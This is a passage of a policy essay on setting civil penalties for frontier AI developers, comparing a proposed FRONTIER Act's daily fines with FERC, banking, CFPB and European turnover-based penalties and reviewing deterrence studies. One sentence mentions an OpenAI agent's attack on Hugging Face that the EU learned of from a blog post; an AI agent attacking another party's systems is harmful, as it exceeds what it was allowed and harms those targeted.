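The judge allowed Barclays to gather new evidence, rejecting FERC's argument that the court should consider only the agency's record. The judge later dismissed the claim against one of the four traders because FERC had missed the five-year deadline, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves $105 Million Settlement Barclays Market Manipulation* (2017). That ruling probably weakened FERC's position on the older trades.

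In a November 2017 settlement, Barclays agreed to pay a $70 million penalty and $35 million in disgorgement without admitting or denying the violations (FERC, *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement*, 2017). The penalty was 16% of what FERC had assessed and at most 11% of the legal maximum. FERC had also assessed $15 million against the head of the trading desk and $1 million against each of the other three traders, but the settlement required payments only from the bank.

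Barclays gained about $34.9 million and paid $105 million, more than ten years after FERC opened its investigation. Ignoring the delay and legal costs, a trader who expected that outcome would break even if the chance of having to pay were 33%. If FERC had collected everything it demanded, the break-even chance would have been about 7%. Collecting less therefore made the penalty a much weaker deterrent.

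Smaller energy traders received smaller reductions. The table compares penalties only and leaves out disgorgement.

| Defendant | FERC's assessment | Settlement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barclays | $435 million | $70 million | 16% |
| City Power Marketing | $14 million | $9 million | 64% |
| City Power's owner | $1 million | $1.42 million | 142% |
| ETRACOM | $2.4 million | About $1.5 million | About 63% |

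In the City Power settlement, the owner agreed to pay more than FERC had assessed against him personally, while his company paid less than FERC had assessed against it. The assessments come from FERC (2017) and the settlement amounts from Bracewell's *New Commission Approves City Power Manipulation Settlement*. In the ETRACOM case, FERC dropped a separate $100,000 penalty against an individual defendant, according to Bracewell's *FERC Approves Settlement of Alleged Market Manipulation Suit*.

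These cases are too few to estimate the discount reliably, and all of them involve alleged manipulation, where FERC has to prove intent. A missed reporting deadline should be easier to prove, so an AI developer might have less bargaining power. But Barclays could afford to litigate for four years, and the largest AI developers could too.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the US Attorney General would sue the developer without a prior agency assessment. This saves a step, but no agency would publish a reasoned calculation like the one for Barclays before the case reached a judge.

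### Bank penalties and the size of the bank

The general bank penalty has three tiers. OCC's internal manual, OCC's *Civil Money Penalties* (2023), explains what puts a bank in each of them:

- **Tier 1, up to $12,567 a day:** any violation of a law, regulation, order or written agreement.
- **Tier 2, up to $62,829 a day:** a violation, a reckless unsafe practice or a breach of fiduciary duty that forms part of a pattern, causes more than a minimal loss to the bank, or benefits the person responsible.
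- **Tier 3, up to $2,513,215 a day:** knowing misconduct that knowingly or recklessly causes a substantial loss to the bank or a substantial gain to the person responsible.

The tiers depend on both the violator's state of mind and the consequences of the violation. A knowing violation falls in the top tier only if it causes a substantial loss to the bank or a substantial gain to the person responsible. The OCC reserves that tier for the most severe cases, those with a substantial impact on the federal banking system.

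The law also limits the top daily amount to 1% of a bank's total assets. For a bank with $100 million in assets, the maximum is $1 million a day rather than $2.5 million. The AI bills have no similar protection for small developers. The FRONTIER Act gives larger developers more duties, but a small developer that files an incident report late faces the same daily maximum as Google.

For the two lower tiers, the OCC scores each case on a matrix that gives the most weight to intent and concealment. Suppose a bank ignored warning signs (21 points) and took timely steps to correct the violation, but it continued after examiners pointed it out (10). The bank disclosed the facts only when asked (6), profited directly (12) and took on some legal risk (8). The violation lasted less than six months (3), and the bank's controls had moderate weaknesses (8), for a total score of 68.

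For that score, the matrix suggests up to $25,000 for a bank with no more than $250 million in assets and up to $80 million for one with more than $1 trillion. Both are total penalties, not daily ones, and both are about 0.01% of assets. If the bank had found, investigated and promptly disclosed all the main problems itself, its score would drop by 20 points, and the upper limits would fall to $10,000 and $40 million. A prompt and complete repair would lower the score by another 20 points, and the matrix would suggest no penalty.

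The daily maximum still limits what the OCC can impose. At the tier 2 rate, a single violation would have to last about three and a half years to allow an $80 million penalty, so large penalties usually depend on counting many violations.

Bank regulators also consider a violator's profit when setting penalties. Under the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Policy Regarding Assessment of Civil Money Penalties*, taking away the gain or compensating for the loss is usually not enough to promote compliance, so the penalty should include an additional deterrent. The FRONTIER Act's penalty clauses contain no instruction to consider a developer's gain.

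### Late and false reports

The nearest banking parallel to the AI reporting duties is a law on reports by foreign banks in the United States, which has three penalty tiers. The lowest, for less serious lapses, is now $4,596. The U.S. Code originally set the middle tier, for late or misleading reports, at $20,000 a day, which is now $45,946 when adjusted for inflation. The highest tier covers false or misleading reports made knowingly or with reckless disregard for accuracy. Its maximum was originally $1 million a day or 1% of the bank's assets, whichever was less, and inflation adjustments have raised the dollar figure to about $2.3 million.

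A foreign bank in the middle tier that files a report 27 days late faces a maximum penalty of about $1.2 million. If it knowingly files a false report and leaves it uncorrected for 27 days, the maximum is about $62 million, provided the bank has enough assets. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer would face up to $27 million for filing a report 27 days late. The bill is harsher than the banking law on late reports but more lenient on knowingly false ones.

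The banking law also counts each day on which the false information "is not corrected," so a bank cannot argue that its violation ended when it submitted the report. The FRONTIER Act leaves open whether penalties continue to add up while a false transparency report stays online. Congress could add similar words to the bill to make clear to developers and judges that they do.

### Tiers by state of mind

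The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces federal consumer finance law, has a simpler system based only on the violator's state of mind. The adjusted maximum daily penalty is $7,217 for any violation and $36,083 for a reckless one (CFPB, 2025). For a knowing violation, it is $1,443,275, according to BankersOnline's *CFPB publishes annual CMP inflation adjustments* (2025).

At these rates, a 27-day violation could cost a company about $195,000 if it made an honest mistake, $974,000 if it was reckless, and $39 million if it acted knowingly. An AI bill with the same tiers would be easier to defend as fair, because a developer that misunderstood a new reporting rule would face a lower maximum than one that hid a theft of model weights.

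The disadvantage is the fortyfold jump in penalties between reckless and knowing violations. In most serious cases, the company and the government would dispute what executives knew. The government would need internal messages or a witness to prove knowledge, and the FRONTIER Act does not protect whistleblowers. A company would also have a reason to keep its executives uninformed, although a court might treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

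Low rates for honest mistakes would also weaken deterrence. A developer that saves $10,000 a day by neglecting its reports would still save money even if it were certain to pay the CFPB's lowest maximum of $7,217 a day. FERC avoids this problem by keeping one high maximum and accounting for intent when it sets each penalty. But its method depends on published guidelines, and the FRONTIER Act neither contains any nor requires the Commerce Department to write them.

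Congress could combine the two approaches by setting a lower maximum for honest mistakes but keeping it well above $7,217. If the maximum were $100,000 a day for mistakes and $1 million a day for reckless or knowing violations, an honest 27-day delay would cost at most $2.7 million. To seek the full $27 million, the government would need to prove only recklessness, not what executives actually knew.

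The bank regulators' procedure would also be fairly easy to copy. Before it assesses a penalty, the OCC normally sends the bank a letter describing the misconduct and allows 15 days for a response, which can include evidence about the bank's finances. Warner's S. 5061 also requires notice before enforcement. The FRONTIER Act does not require notice for its ordinary daily penalties, so a developer that misread a deadline might first learn of its mistake when the government sues.

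## Fixed sums and penalties tied to a firm's size

A company that breaks one rule for a whole year would owe at most $365 million under the FRONTIER Act's ordinary daily penalty. Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in that much in a little over six hours. Critics of fixed sums usually object that a company this rich will treat the penalty as a cost of doing business. European laws instead tie the maximum fine to a company's revenue, and two US state bills once tied it to the cost of training a model. Both methods would charge OpenAI more than a start-up for the same breach, but neither measures how much damage the breach could do.

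### What $1 million a day costs each developer

The table compares the daily maximum with each company's average revenue per day. The last two rows show hypothetical companies that have just passed the FRONTIER Act's revenue thresholds.

| Company | Revenue | Revenue per day | $1 million as a share of that | Time needed to take in $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $127.6 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $1.39 billion | 0.07% | 1 minute |
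| Meta | About $201 billion in 2025 | $551 million | 0.2% | 3 minutes |
| Anthropic | $17 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $185 million | 0.5% | 8 minutes |
| OpenAI | $10 billion, third quarter of 2026 | $109 million | 0.9% | 13 minutes |
| Smallest "very large" developer | $5 billion over three years | $4.6 million | 22% | 5 hours |
| Smallest "large" developer | $50 million over three years | $46,000 | 2,190% | 22 days |

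The Alphabet figure comes from *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (Xinhua, 2026), the Anthropic figure from *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), and the OpenAI figure from *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, so its size depends on whether the law counts only the AI business or the whole group.

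The fine is even smaller relative to what the companies spend. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue and operating loss imply costs of about $23.5 billion, or $255 million a day. The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The overrun of about $20 billion would pay the maximum daily penalty for one violation for 55 years.

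Anthropic lost about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters because it cut prices and gave discounts, Nolan reports. That is more than a year and a half of the maximum penalty. At the end of September the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to pay $1 million a day for 400 years. It raised over $100 billion more when it went public in November. Not all of this money is free to spend. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, and Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion in commitments, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

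Measured against profit, the penalty is less trivial for the younger companies. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and a penalty of $1 million a day throughout the quarter would have taken 9% of it. In the third quarter, the same penalty would have increased Anthropic's $567 million operating loss by 16%. It would have taken about 0.2% of Alphabet's $40.6 billion operating income that quarter.

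A judge weighing a company's ability to pay would need to read its accounts carefully. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the same six months.

### The same fine at the two thresholds

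The FRONTIER Act's maximum daily penalty, charged for a full year, would total 7.3 times the three-year revenue of the smallest "large" developer and 7.3% of the three-year revenue of the smallest "very large" one. That is about 22 times the first company's average annual revenue and 22% of the second's.

Revenue understates the smaller company's wealth. To count as "large," it must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the same 36 months, so it probably has wealthy investors. The maximum penalty for a year is 37% of that $1 billion, compared with about 4% of the $10 billion that the smallest "very large" developer must have spent. As a share of revenue, the same fine is therefore 100 times as large for the smaller company, but as a share of spending it is only ten times as large.

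A developer has to pass both tests, which leaves a gap in the bill. A laboratory that had spent $20 billion on AI and sold almost nothing would not be a "large" developer, let alone a "very large" one. It would keep the basic reporting duties but not need a safety framework or an audit. The official in charge could not close the gap by regulation, because the U.S. House bill lets that official raise the thresholds but not lower them.

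### How the alternatives work

Four European laws cap fines at a percentage of turnover (revenue). Of these, only the EU AI Act has rules specifically for developers of general-purpose AI models, the category that includes systems like ChatGPT and Claude.

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the European Commission fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, whereas most of the FRONTIER Act's penalties apply regardless of fault. It must also consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. A longer breach can bring a larger fine but does not raise the maximum.

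Because the maximum depends on the previous year's turnover, it rises quickly for a fast-growing company. OpenAI's revenue was $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), so a fine decided in 2026 could reach $392 million. The company expects revenue of about $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027. If it meets those forecasts, the maximum would be $1.05 billion for a decision in 2027 and $3.15 billion for one in 2028, so the Commission could raise the maximum eightfold by taking two more years to decide the case.

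The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, similarly caps its upper-tier fines at 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, and its lower-tier fines at 2% or €10 million, whichever is higher in each case. Britain's Online Safety Act, which covers illegal and harmful content online, allows fines of up to 10% of "qualifying worldwide revenue" or £18 million, whichever is higher. The communications regulator, Ofcom, defines which revenue qualifies.

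The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, is the closest European parallel to a daily penalty. On top of a fine of up to 6% of annual turnover, the Commission can order a very large platform to pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions. These payments start on a date the Commission sets in advance, so a platform can avoid them by complying before then. A developer under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, may already owe months of penalties when the government first contacts it.

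California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, based its maximum penalty on the cost of training the model rather than the size of the company. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, at average cloud prices, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety, so a late report alone would not have triggered them.

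An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also based its penalties on training cost. A later version replaced these with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, the same amounts that SB 1047's percentages give for a model that cost $100 million to train. The final law's maximum is $3 million, which OpenAI now takes in as revenue in about 40 minutes.

The next table applies each formula to OpenAI, with expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion, and to a hypothetical start-up with revenue of $20 million a year. At that rate, the start-up would pass the FRONTIER Act's $50 million threshold after three years. For SB 1047, the table assumes that OpenAI's model cost $1 billion to train and the start-up's just over $100 million. Currency conversions use $1.15 to the euro and $1.30 to the pound, and the results are rounded.

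| Penalty | How the maximum is calculated | OpenAI | Start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, one violation for a year | $1 million × 365 days | $365 million | $365 million |
| EU AI Act | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.05 billion | $17 million |
| GDPR, upper tier | 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | $1.4 billion | $23 million |
| DSA fine | 6% of turnover | $2.1 billion | $1.2 million |
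| DSA periodic payments for a year | 5% of average daily turnover × 365 days | $1.75 billion | $1 million |
| Online Safety Act | 10% of qualifying revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher | $3.5 billion | $23 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of training cost | $100 million | $10 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | 30% of training cost | $300 million | $30 million |

The DSA and the Online Safety Act regulate online services rather than model training, so their rows show only what the formulas would give. The Online Safety Act row also assumes all the revenue qualifies.

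OpenAI would face a higher maximum under every European formula than for a year-long violation of the FRONTIER Act, while the start-up would face a much lower one. The AI Act fine could still take 86% of the start-up's annual revenue, because the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. The AI Act's maximum is therefore also a fixed sum for small developers. For most of its other fines, the Act limits small companies to the lower of the fixed sum and the percentage of turnover, but Article 101, which sets this fine, has no such rule.

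For a company with $7.3 billion in annual revenue, the DSA's 5% of average daily turnover equals the FRONTIER Act's daily penalty of $1 million. Smaller companies would pay less per day under the DSA formula, and larger ones would pay more. At third-quarter revenue levels, the DSA rate would be about $9 million a day for Anthropic and $69 million for Alphabet. Even the FRONTIER Act's $10 million penalty for defying an emergency order is only 0.7% of Alphabet's daily revenue.

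### The case for scaling

The best argument for scaling fines to a firm's size is that large companies often gain more from the same breach. Suppose that releasing a model without waiting for a safety test raises a company's revenue by 2% on each day it saves. OpenAI, with revenue of $35 billion a year, would gain about $1.9 million a day, and the start-up would gain $1,100. A fine of $1 million a day would cover only about half of OpenAI's gain, even if the company were certain to pay it, but would be about 900 times the start-up's gain. A fine of 5% of daily revenue would be two and a half times the gain for both.

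European legislators have repeatedly accepted this reasoning, and their "whichever is higher" rule protects the public from fines that are too small. The sponsors of the main federal bills have not accepted it, although the FRONTIER Act does account for size through its duties, because a very large developer has more rules to follow and each breach carries its own daily penalty. US banking law also considers size, but its limit of 1% of a bank's assets can only reduce a fine, which protects small banks from fines that are too large.

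### Why revenue can be a poor measure

The example above works because the gain rises with revenue, but for many breaches it doesn't. Filing an incident report takes a few days of staff time at Google or at a start-up, and a company that files late mostly saves that time and some embarrassment. A fine of one million dollars a day is large for either company and may be far more than it saved, even if the fine looks trivial next to total revenue.

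The harm a model causes does not depend on its developer's revenue. If thieves copy a dangerous model's weights, the damage depends on the model and what the thieves do with it, not on how many subscriptions the developer has sold. Polinsky and Shavell's rule bases fines on the harm and the chance of having to pay, not on revenue. In his SB 1047 veto message, Newsom warned that small, specialized models could be as dangerous as the most expensive ones. He was objecting to which models the bill covered, not to its penalties, but his point also counts against any fine based on the size of the company or the cost of the model.

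A penalty set as a percentage of turnover fails most clearly for start-ups with a lot of funding and little revenue. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and no sales would owe nothing under the DSA's formula and at most €15 million under the AI Act. The fixed daily penalty would reach that amount in 17 days and keep growing. Turnover can also overstate a company's ability to pay. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*), so its investors would have had to cover any fine.

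Conglomerates have the opposite complaint, because a fine based on company-wide revenue also counts their other businesses. If Alphabet's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a year, a 3% fine could reach $15.3 billion, nearly 15 times OpenAI's maximum for the same breach. Three quarters of that revenue comes from Google Services, which includes search, advertising and YouTube. Counting only revenue from Google Cloud, which sells AI models and computing to businesses, would reduce the maximum to $3.7 billion.

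But the rest of Alphabet's revenue may also depend on AI. The company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits its AI investments with driving the growth in search queries, Xinhua reports, and its Gemini app has a billion users. A rule limited to "AI revenue" would give accountants a strong reason to record as much income as possible under search. Counting the whole group's revenue is cruder but much harder to manipulate.

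Lawmakers also have to define which companies' turnover counts. The GDPR treats companies under common control as a single undertaking, and the EU's highest court has confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the whole undertaking's turnover. Article 101 of the AI Act refers only to the provider's turnover, so it is less clear whether the rest of the group counts. If only the model's legal owner counted, a conglomerate could lower its maximum fine by putting its AI laboratory in a subsidiary with few sales. SpaceX, valued at $1.77 trillion when it went public in June according to Nolan, would then face a maximum based on xAI's revenue alone. Under the broader reading, the maximum for a breach by xAI would also take into account revenue from rockets and satellite internet.

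The FRONTIER Act adds affiliates' revenue and spending to the developer's, but its definition of an affiliate is poorly drafted. It covers a company that controls, or is under common control with, another "through an intermediary," while laws usually cover direct control as well. Read literally, the bill would count a parent that owns its AI laboratory through a holding company but not one that owns it directly. A court might well read the definition to include direct control. If Congress ever based the penalty itself on group revenue, though, billions of dollars could depend on the wording.

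### Training cost as the measure

Basing the fine on training cost avoids several of these problems. The fine does not depend on Alphabet's advertising business, and it still applies to a laboratory that has spent heavily but sold nothing. It also tends to rise with a model's capability, since companies usually spend more to train more capable models.

However, the maximums under SB 1047 were lower than they sound. A first violation could bring a $365 million penalty only if the model had cost at least $3.65 billion to train. The maximum also did not grow with time, so a developer already in violation would not increase it by waiting another month to comply.

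The cost of a training run is harder to establish than a company's revenue, which auditors check every year. Anthropic told investors that computing power bought on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than power from its multi-year deals. The same training run could therefore cost one company quite different amounts, depending on which contracts supplied the computing power. SB 1047 used average market prices, which treats every developer alike but may not match what any of them paid. If prices fell, the penalty for an equally powerful model would also shrink.

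If a developer with six models breaches a company-wide duty, such as the duty to publish a safety framework, it is unclear which model's cost should set the fine. The most expensive one would be the natural choice, but the law would have to specify it. A cheap model can also be dangerous if its developer trained it on the outputs of an expensive one.

### The missing overall limit

Supporters of a fixed daily sum can reply that it has no overall ceiling. Penalties under the FRONTIER Act would reach OpenAI's $1.05 billion maximum under the AI Act if one violation lasted 1,050 days, three lasted 350 days each, or ten lasted 105 days each. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, equals the penalty for about 138 days of a single FRONTIER Act violation.

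This reply is strong for long breaches but weak for short ones. Skipping a test before release may count as one day of violation, with a maximum penalty of $1 million, while the AI Act would allow a fine of up to 3% of turnover for a breach of any length. The reply is also much weaker for Alphabet, which would need about 15,300 days of violation to reach its AI Act maximum. The lack of a ceiling hurts small companies most, because the start-up could not survive even one year-long violation, while Alphabet could survive ten.

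Congress could combine the two methods by setting the daily maximum at $1 million or 1% of the group's average daily revenue, whichever is higher. At third-quarter revenue levels, that would leave OpenAI's maximum almost unchanged at $1.1 million a day and raise Anthropic's to $1.8 million and Alphabet's to $13.9 million. A separate limit for small developers, based on their assets as in banking law, would keep the fine for a late report from bankrupting one. Assets are a better basis for that limit than revenue because a start-up with little revenue but billions from investors would still face a serious fine.

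### How the Commission has used its powers

The European Commission has so far used its AI Act powers to request information from model developers. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most capable models, which the law classes as posing systemic risk, received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative.

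Mills counts more than 30 recipients and dates the letters to September 1. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish site TIC's en la Web, reports that the Commission publicly confirmed the requests that day, which probably explains the different date. It describes one line of inquiry into the safety of the most advanced models and another into copyright and transparency. The second focuses on companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published the required summaries of their training data.

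A developer that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers can face the full 3% fine. The Commission can therefore punish a company for hiding information without first proving that its model was unsafe. The office can also demand access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and have the model withdrawn from the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

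For a large developer, withdrawal from the EU market may be the more serious threat. If a company earned a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a fine of 3% of its annual revenue would cost it as much as losing all its EU sales for 55 days. A longer ban would cost more than the fine, and a rich company's loss would be in proportion to its EU sales without any formula based on turnover.

The Commission may struggle to find violations. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively. The office has since opened channels for public complaints, whistleblowers, and businesses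 that build on other companies' models.

Britain has no equivalent law for model developers, but the Online Safety Act can apply to AI products that operate on a regulated platform. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexualized images people had made with Grok. The Act would not require xAI to report a theft of Grok's weights.

No fine against a model developer under Article 101 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The Commission will base any fine it imposes in 2027 on 2026 turnover, which for OpenAI is nearly three times the 2025 figure.

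## What studies of fined companies show

There are no fines under the frontier AI laws to study yet, so the evidence on how companies respond comes from paper mills, refineries and other workplaces, where fines usually reduce violations. A modest fine can have a large effect if other companies hear about it, but increasing its size seems to add much less.

### One fine and the neighboring mills

Paper mills discharge wastewater, and their permits limit how much organic matter and solid waste it may contain. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large American mills from 1988 to 1996, a period in which the mills reported their own discharges every month. The mills committed 423 violations. Regulators carried out 2,132 inspections but imposed only 24 fines, which averaged $48,000 and ranged from $500 to $600,000.

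The two economists estimated how each fine affected later violations, both at the fined mill and at others under the same regulator. One additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of this drop came from mills learning that the regulator was willing to issue fines. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others, and the difference was not statistically significant.

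The reduction varied by state, from 31% to 75%, and faded quickly. The part due to the regulator's reputation fell from about 64% in the first year to 27% in the second.

Formal orders and notices that carried no fine had no detectable effect on compliance. An extra inspection improved compliance a little, but much less than an extra fine did. The mills already received about one inspection a year, and the study could measure only the effect of additional ones, so it does not show that regulators could stop inspecting.

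Twenty-four fines are too few to support such a large estimate with much confidence, especially since only eight of the 23 regulators in the sample imposed any. A regulator is also more likely to fine someone after an unusually bad year, and violations might then fall the next year even without a fine. Shimshack and Ward controlled for many differences between mills and states, but this may not have removed the whole problem. I am more cautious about the exact size of the effect than about its direction.

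### Whether a bigger fine works better

In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sharply raised its penalties for breaking hazardous-waste rules. *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations* (Stafford, 2002) compared violations before and after the change and found that the higher penalties reduced them. Shimshack and Ward point out that the study had no data on the fines companies actually paid. It measured how companies responded to the threat of higher penalties, which makes it the closest parallel to Congress writing a new maximum into law. However, other changes around 1991 may have contributed to the drop in violations.

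In the paper mill data, a 1% increase in fines was associated with a 0.11% fall in the probability of a violation over the next year. If that relationship held for larger changes, doubling a fine would reduce violations by about 7%, and increasing it tenfold would reduce them by about 22%.

Even these figures probably don't isolate the effect of a fine's size. The calculation treats a year without a fine as a year with a $0 fine, so the estimate depends heavily on the difference between no fine and some fine. The data include only 24 fines, which is too few to learn much about whether a $500,000 fine works better than a $50,000 one.

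Becker reported a belief in the courts that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. The belief may well be right, but the evidence for it is also mixed. According to the literature review in *Certainty of Punishment*, observational studies tend to support it, while experiments find the opposite. The paper also notes that earlier studies of regulatory compliance estimated the two effects separately without formally comparing them.

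Some companies also break rules because they don't understand them. Stafford tested this on hazardous-waste rules in *Rational or Confused Polluters* and concluded that both calculation and confusion were needed to explain who complied. A larger fine may persuade a confused company to hire a lawyer, but clearer rules would be cheaper. Confusion is likely in the first years of an AI law, when companies may not know, for example, which log entry starts a 72-hour deadline.

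### Raising the fine for repeat offenders

In 2011 someone at a large Texas oil refinery closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, which leaked benzene and other pollutants. The refinery became a "high priority violator," a status that brings more inspections and higher fines. When it had another small release in 2012, it paid twice the usual fine. It lost that status in 2013, after making two investments in pollution control and monitoring.

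Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, tried to measure what this kind of escalation achieves under the Clean Air Act. They used seven years of records, with over 2.3 million quarterly observations, on nearly all facilities in the most polluting industries. From these they estimated how much of a burden inspections, fines, the high-priority label and fixing the problem are for each type of plant. For most plants, investing in cleaner equipment was about as burdensome as paying $218,000 to $450,000 in fines.

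They then simulated what would happen if the EPA stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly. If it collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To prevent that rise, it would have to collect more than six times as much in fines.

Escalation works in this model because a plant with a first violation pays little if it fixes the problem and a lot if it doesn't. If the regulator charges the maximum immediately, plants that were about to fix the problem anyway pay as much as those that weren't.

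Making the existing escalation steeper would reduce pollution damage only slightly. When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines on high-priority violators in the simulation, total fines rose by 13% and pollution damage fell by 3.3%. These results come from a model rather than an experiment and assume plants correctly anticipate how regulators will behave.

Shimshack and Ward (2019) note that the EPA, the Securities and Exchange Commission, FERC and other agencies routinely treat repeat offenders more harshly. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could do something similar by setting the penalty for a first violation well below the maximum and raising it for later ones. That would work best if developers knew in advance that penalties would rise, for instance from guidelines like FERC's.

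### Publicity

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces federal workplace safety rules, began a publicity policy in 2009. If an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions, the agency normally sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications. It did not publicly announce the cutoff.

A workplace with $41,000 in OSHA penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but it is far more likely to appear in the newspaper. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used this difference in coverage to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the penalty. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73% fewer violations, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association (*Regulation by shaming*, 2020). They also had fewer injuries.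 Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

The number of inspections needed to match the effect of one press release depends on the assumptions used. An earlier draft of *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2017) gave a conservative estimate of at least 40, and even that would make a press release a very efficient way to improve compliance.

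After a press release about a neighboring workplace, workplaces improved only in areas with strong unions. Workers probably read about the danger and used the news to demand safer conditions, which they could do only if they had bargaining power. Johnson (2022), presenting *Regulation by Shaming* at Rutgers University, said the effect was also larger in places with healthy local newspapers.

AI engineers rarely have unions, but their employers compete hard to hire them, which gives them some of the power a union would. Publicity might add less in other ways, because reporters already cover every large AI developer, whereas a poultry plant that OSHA named in the local newspaper had probably attracted little attention before. A federal lawsuit against a large AI developer would make national news without a press release.

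A 2014 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime, led by the criminologist Sally Simpson, found that crime fell most consistently where governments combined measures such as inspections, penalties and education. The review found weak evidence that new laws or punishment alone deterred companies.

### The day-care fine

The best-known study of a fine that backfired took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents arrived late to collect their children. After four weeks, six of the centers, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for arriving ten or more minutes late. They dropped it without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

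The table gives the average number of late arrivals per center each week, calculated from the figures for each center.

| Period | Six centers with the fine | Four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, with the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after its removal | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness among parents doubled after the fine was introduced and stayed high after it was removed. The increase took several weeks, as if parents were testing what would happen.

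Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. The first is that the fine gave parents information about the consequences of lateness. The contract had not mentioned lateness, so a parent who often came late might have worried about something worse than a fine, such as losing the child's place. Once the centers announced the fine, parents could conclude that 10 shekels was the worst they would face, and they still believed this after the centers dropped it.

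The second explanation is that parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as doing them a favor, which they tried not to abuse. The fine turned the favor into a service with a price, and people feel free to buy as much of a service as they like. After the fine was removed, parents kept using the service. The data fit both explanations and do not show which is right.

The small size of the fine matters a great deal. It was less than 1% of the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels, while the fine for illegal parking was 75 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, and parents rarely came more than half an hour late, so the fine was close to the market price of the extra care. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. They mention American day-care centers with higher charges that grow with the length of the delay, where lateness seems rare, although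 they had not studied this systematically.

A daily penalty grows with delay in the same way. Parents also knew the center would notice every late arrival, so the study is a reason not to rely on certain detection alone.

The information explanation is more worrying for AI policy. A developer that ignores safety warnings today doesn't know how the public, Congress or the courts will react. If a statute made a fixed fine the only consequence, the developer could calculate the risk and might take more of it. The FRONTIER Act's provision for court orders reduces this danger.

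### How investors react

A fined company may lose more than the amount it pays if customers and investors stop trusting it. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) tests this by comparing the fall in a company's share value when news of a violation broke with what the company paid in fines, damages and cleanup. If the shares lost $100 million in value and those payments came to $20 million, the remaining $80 million would count as a loss of reputation.

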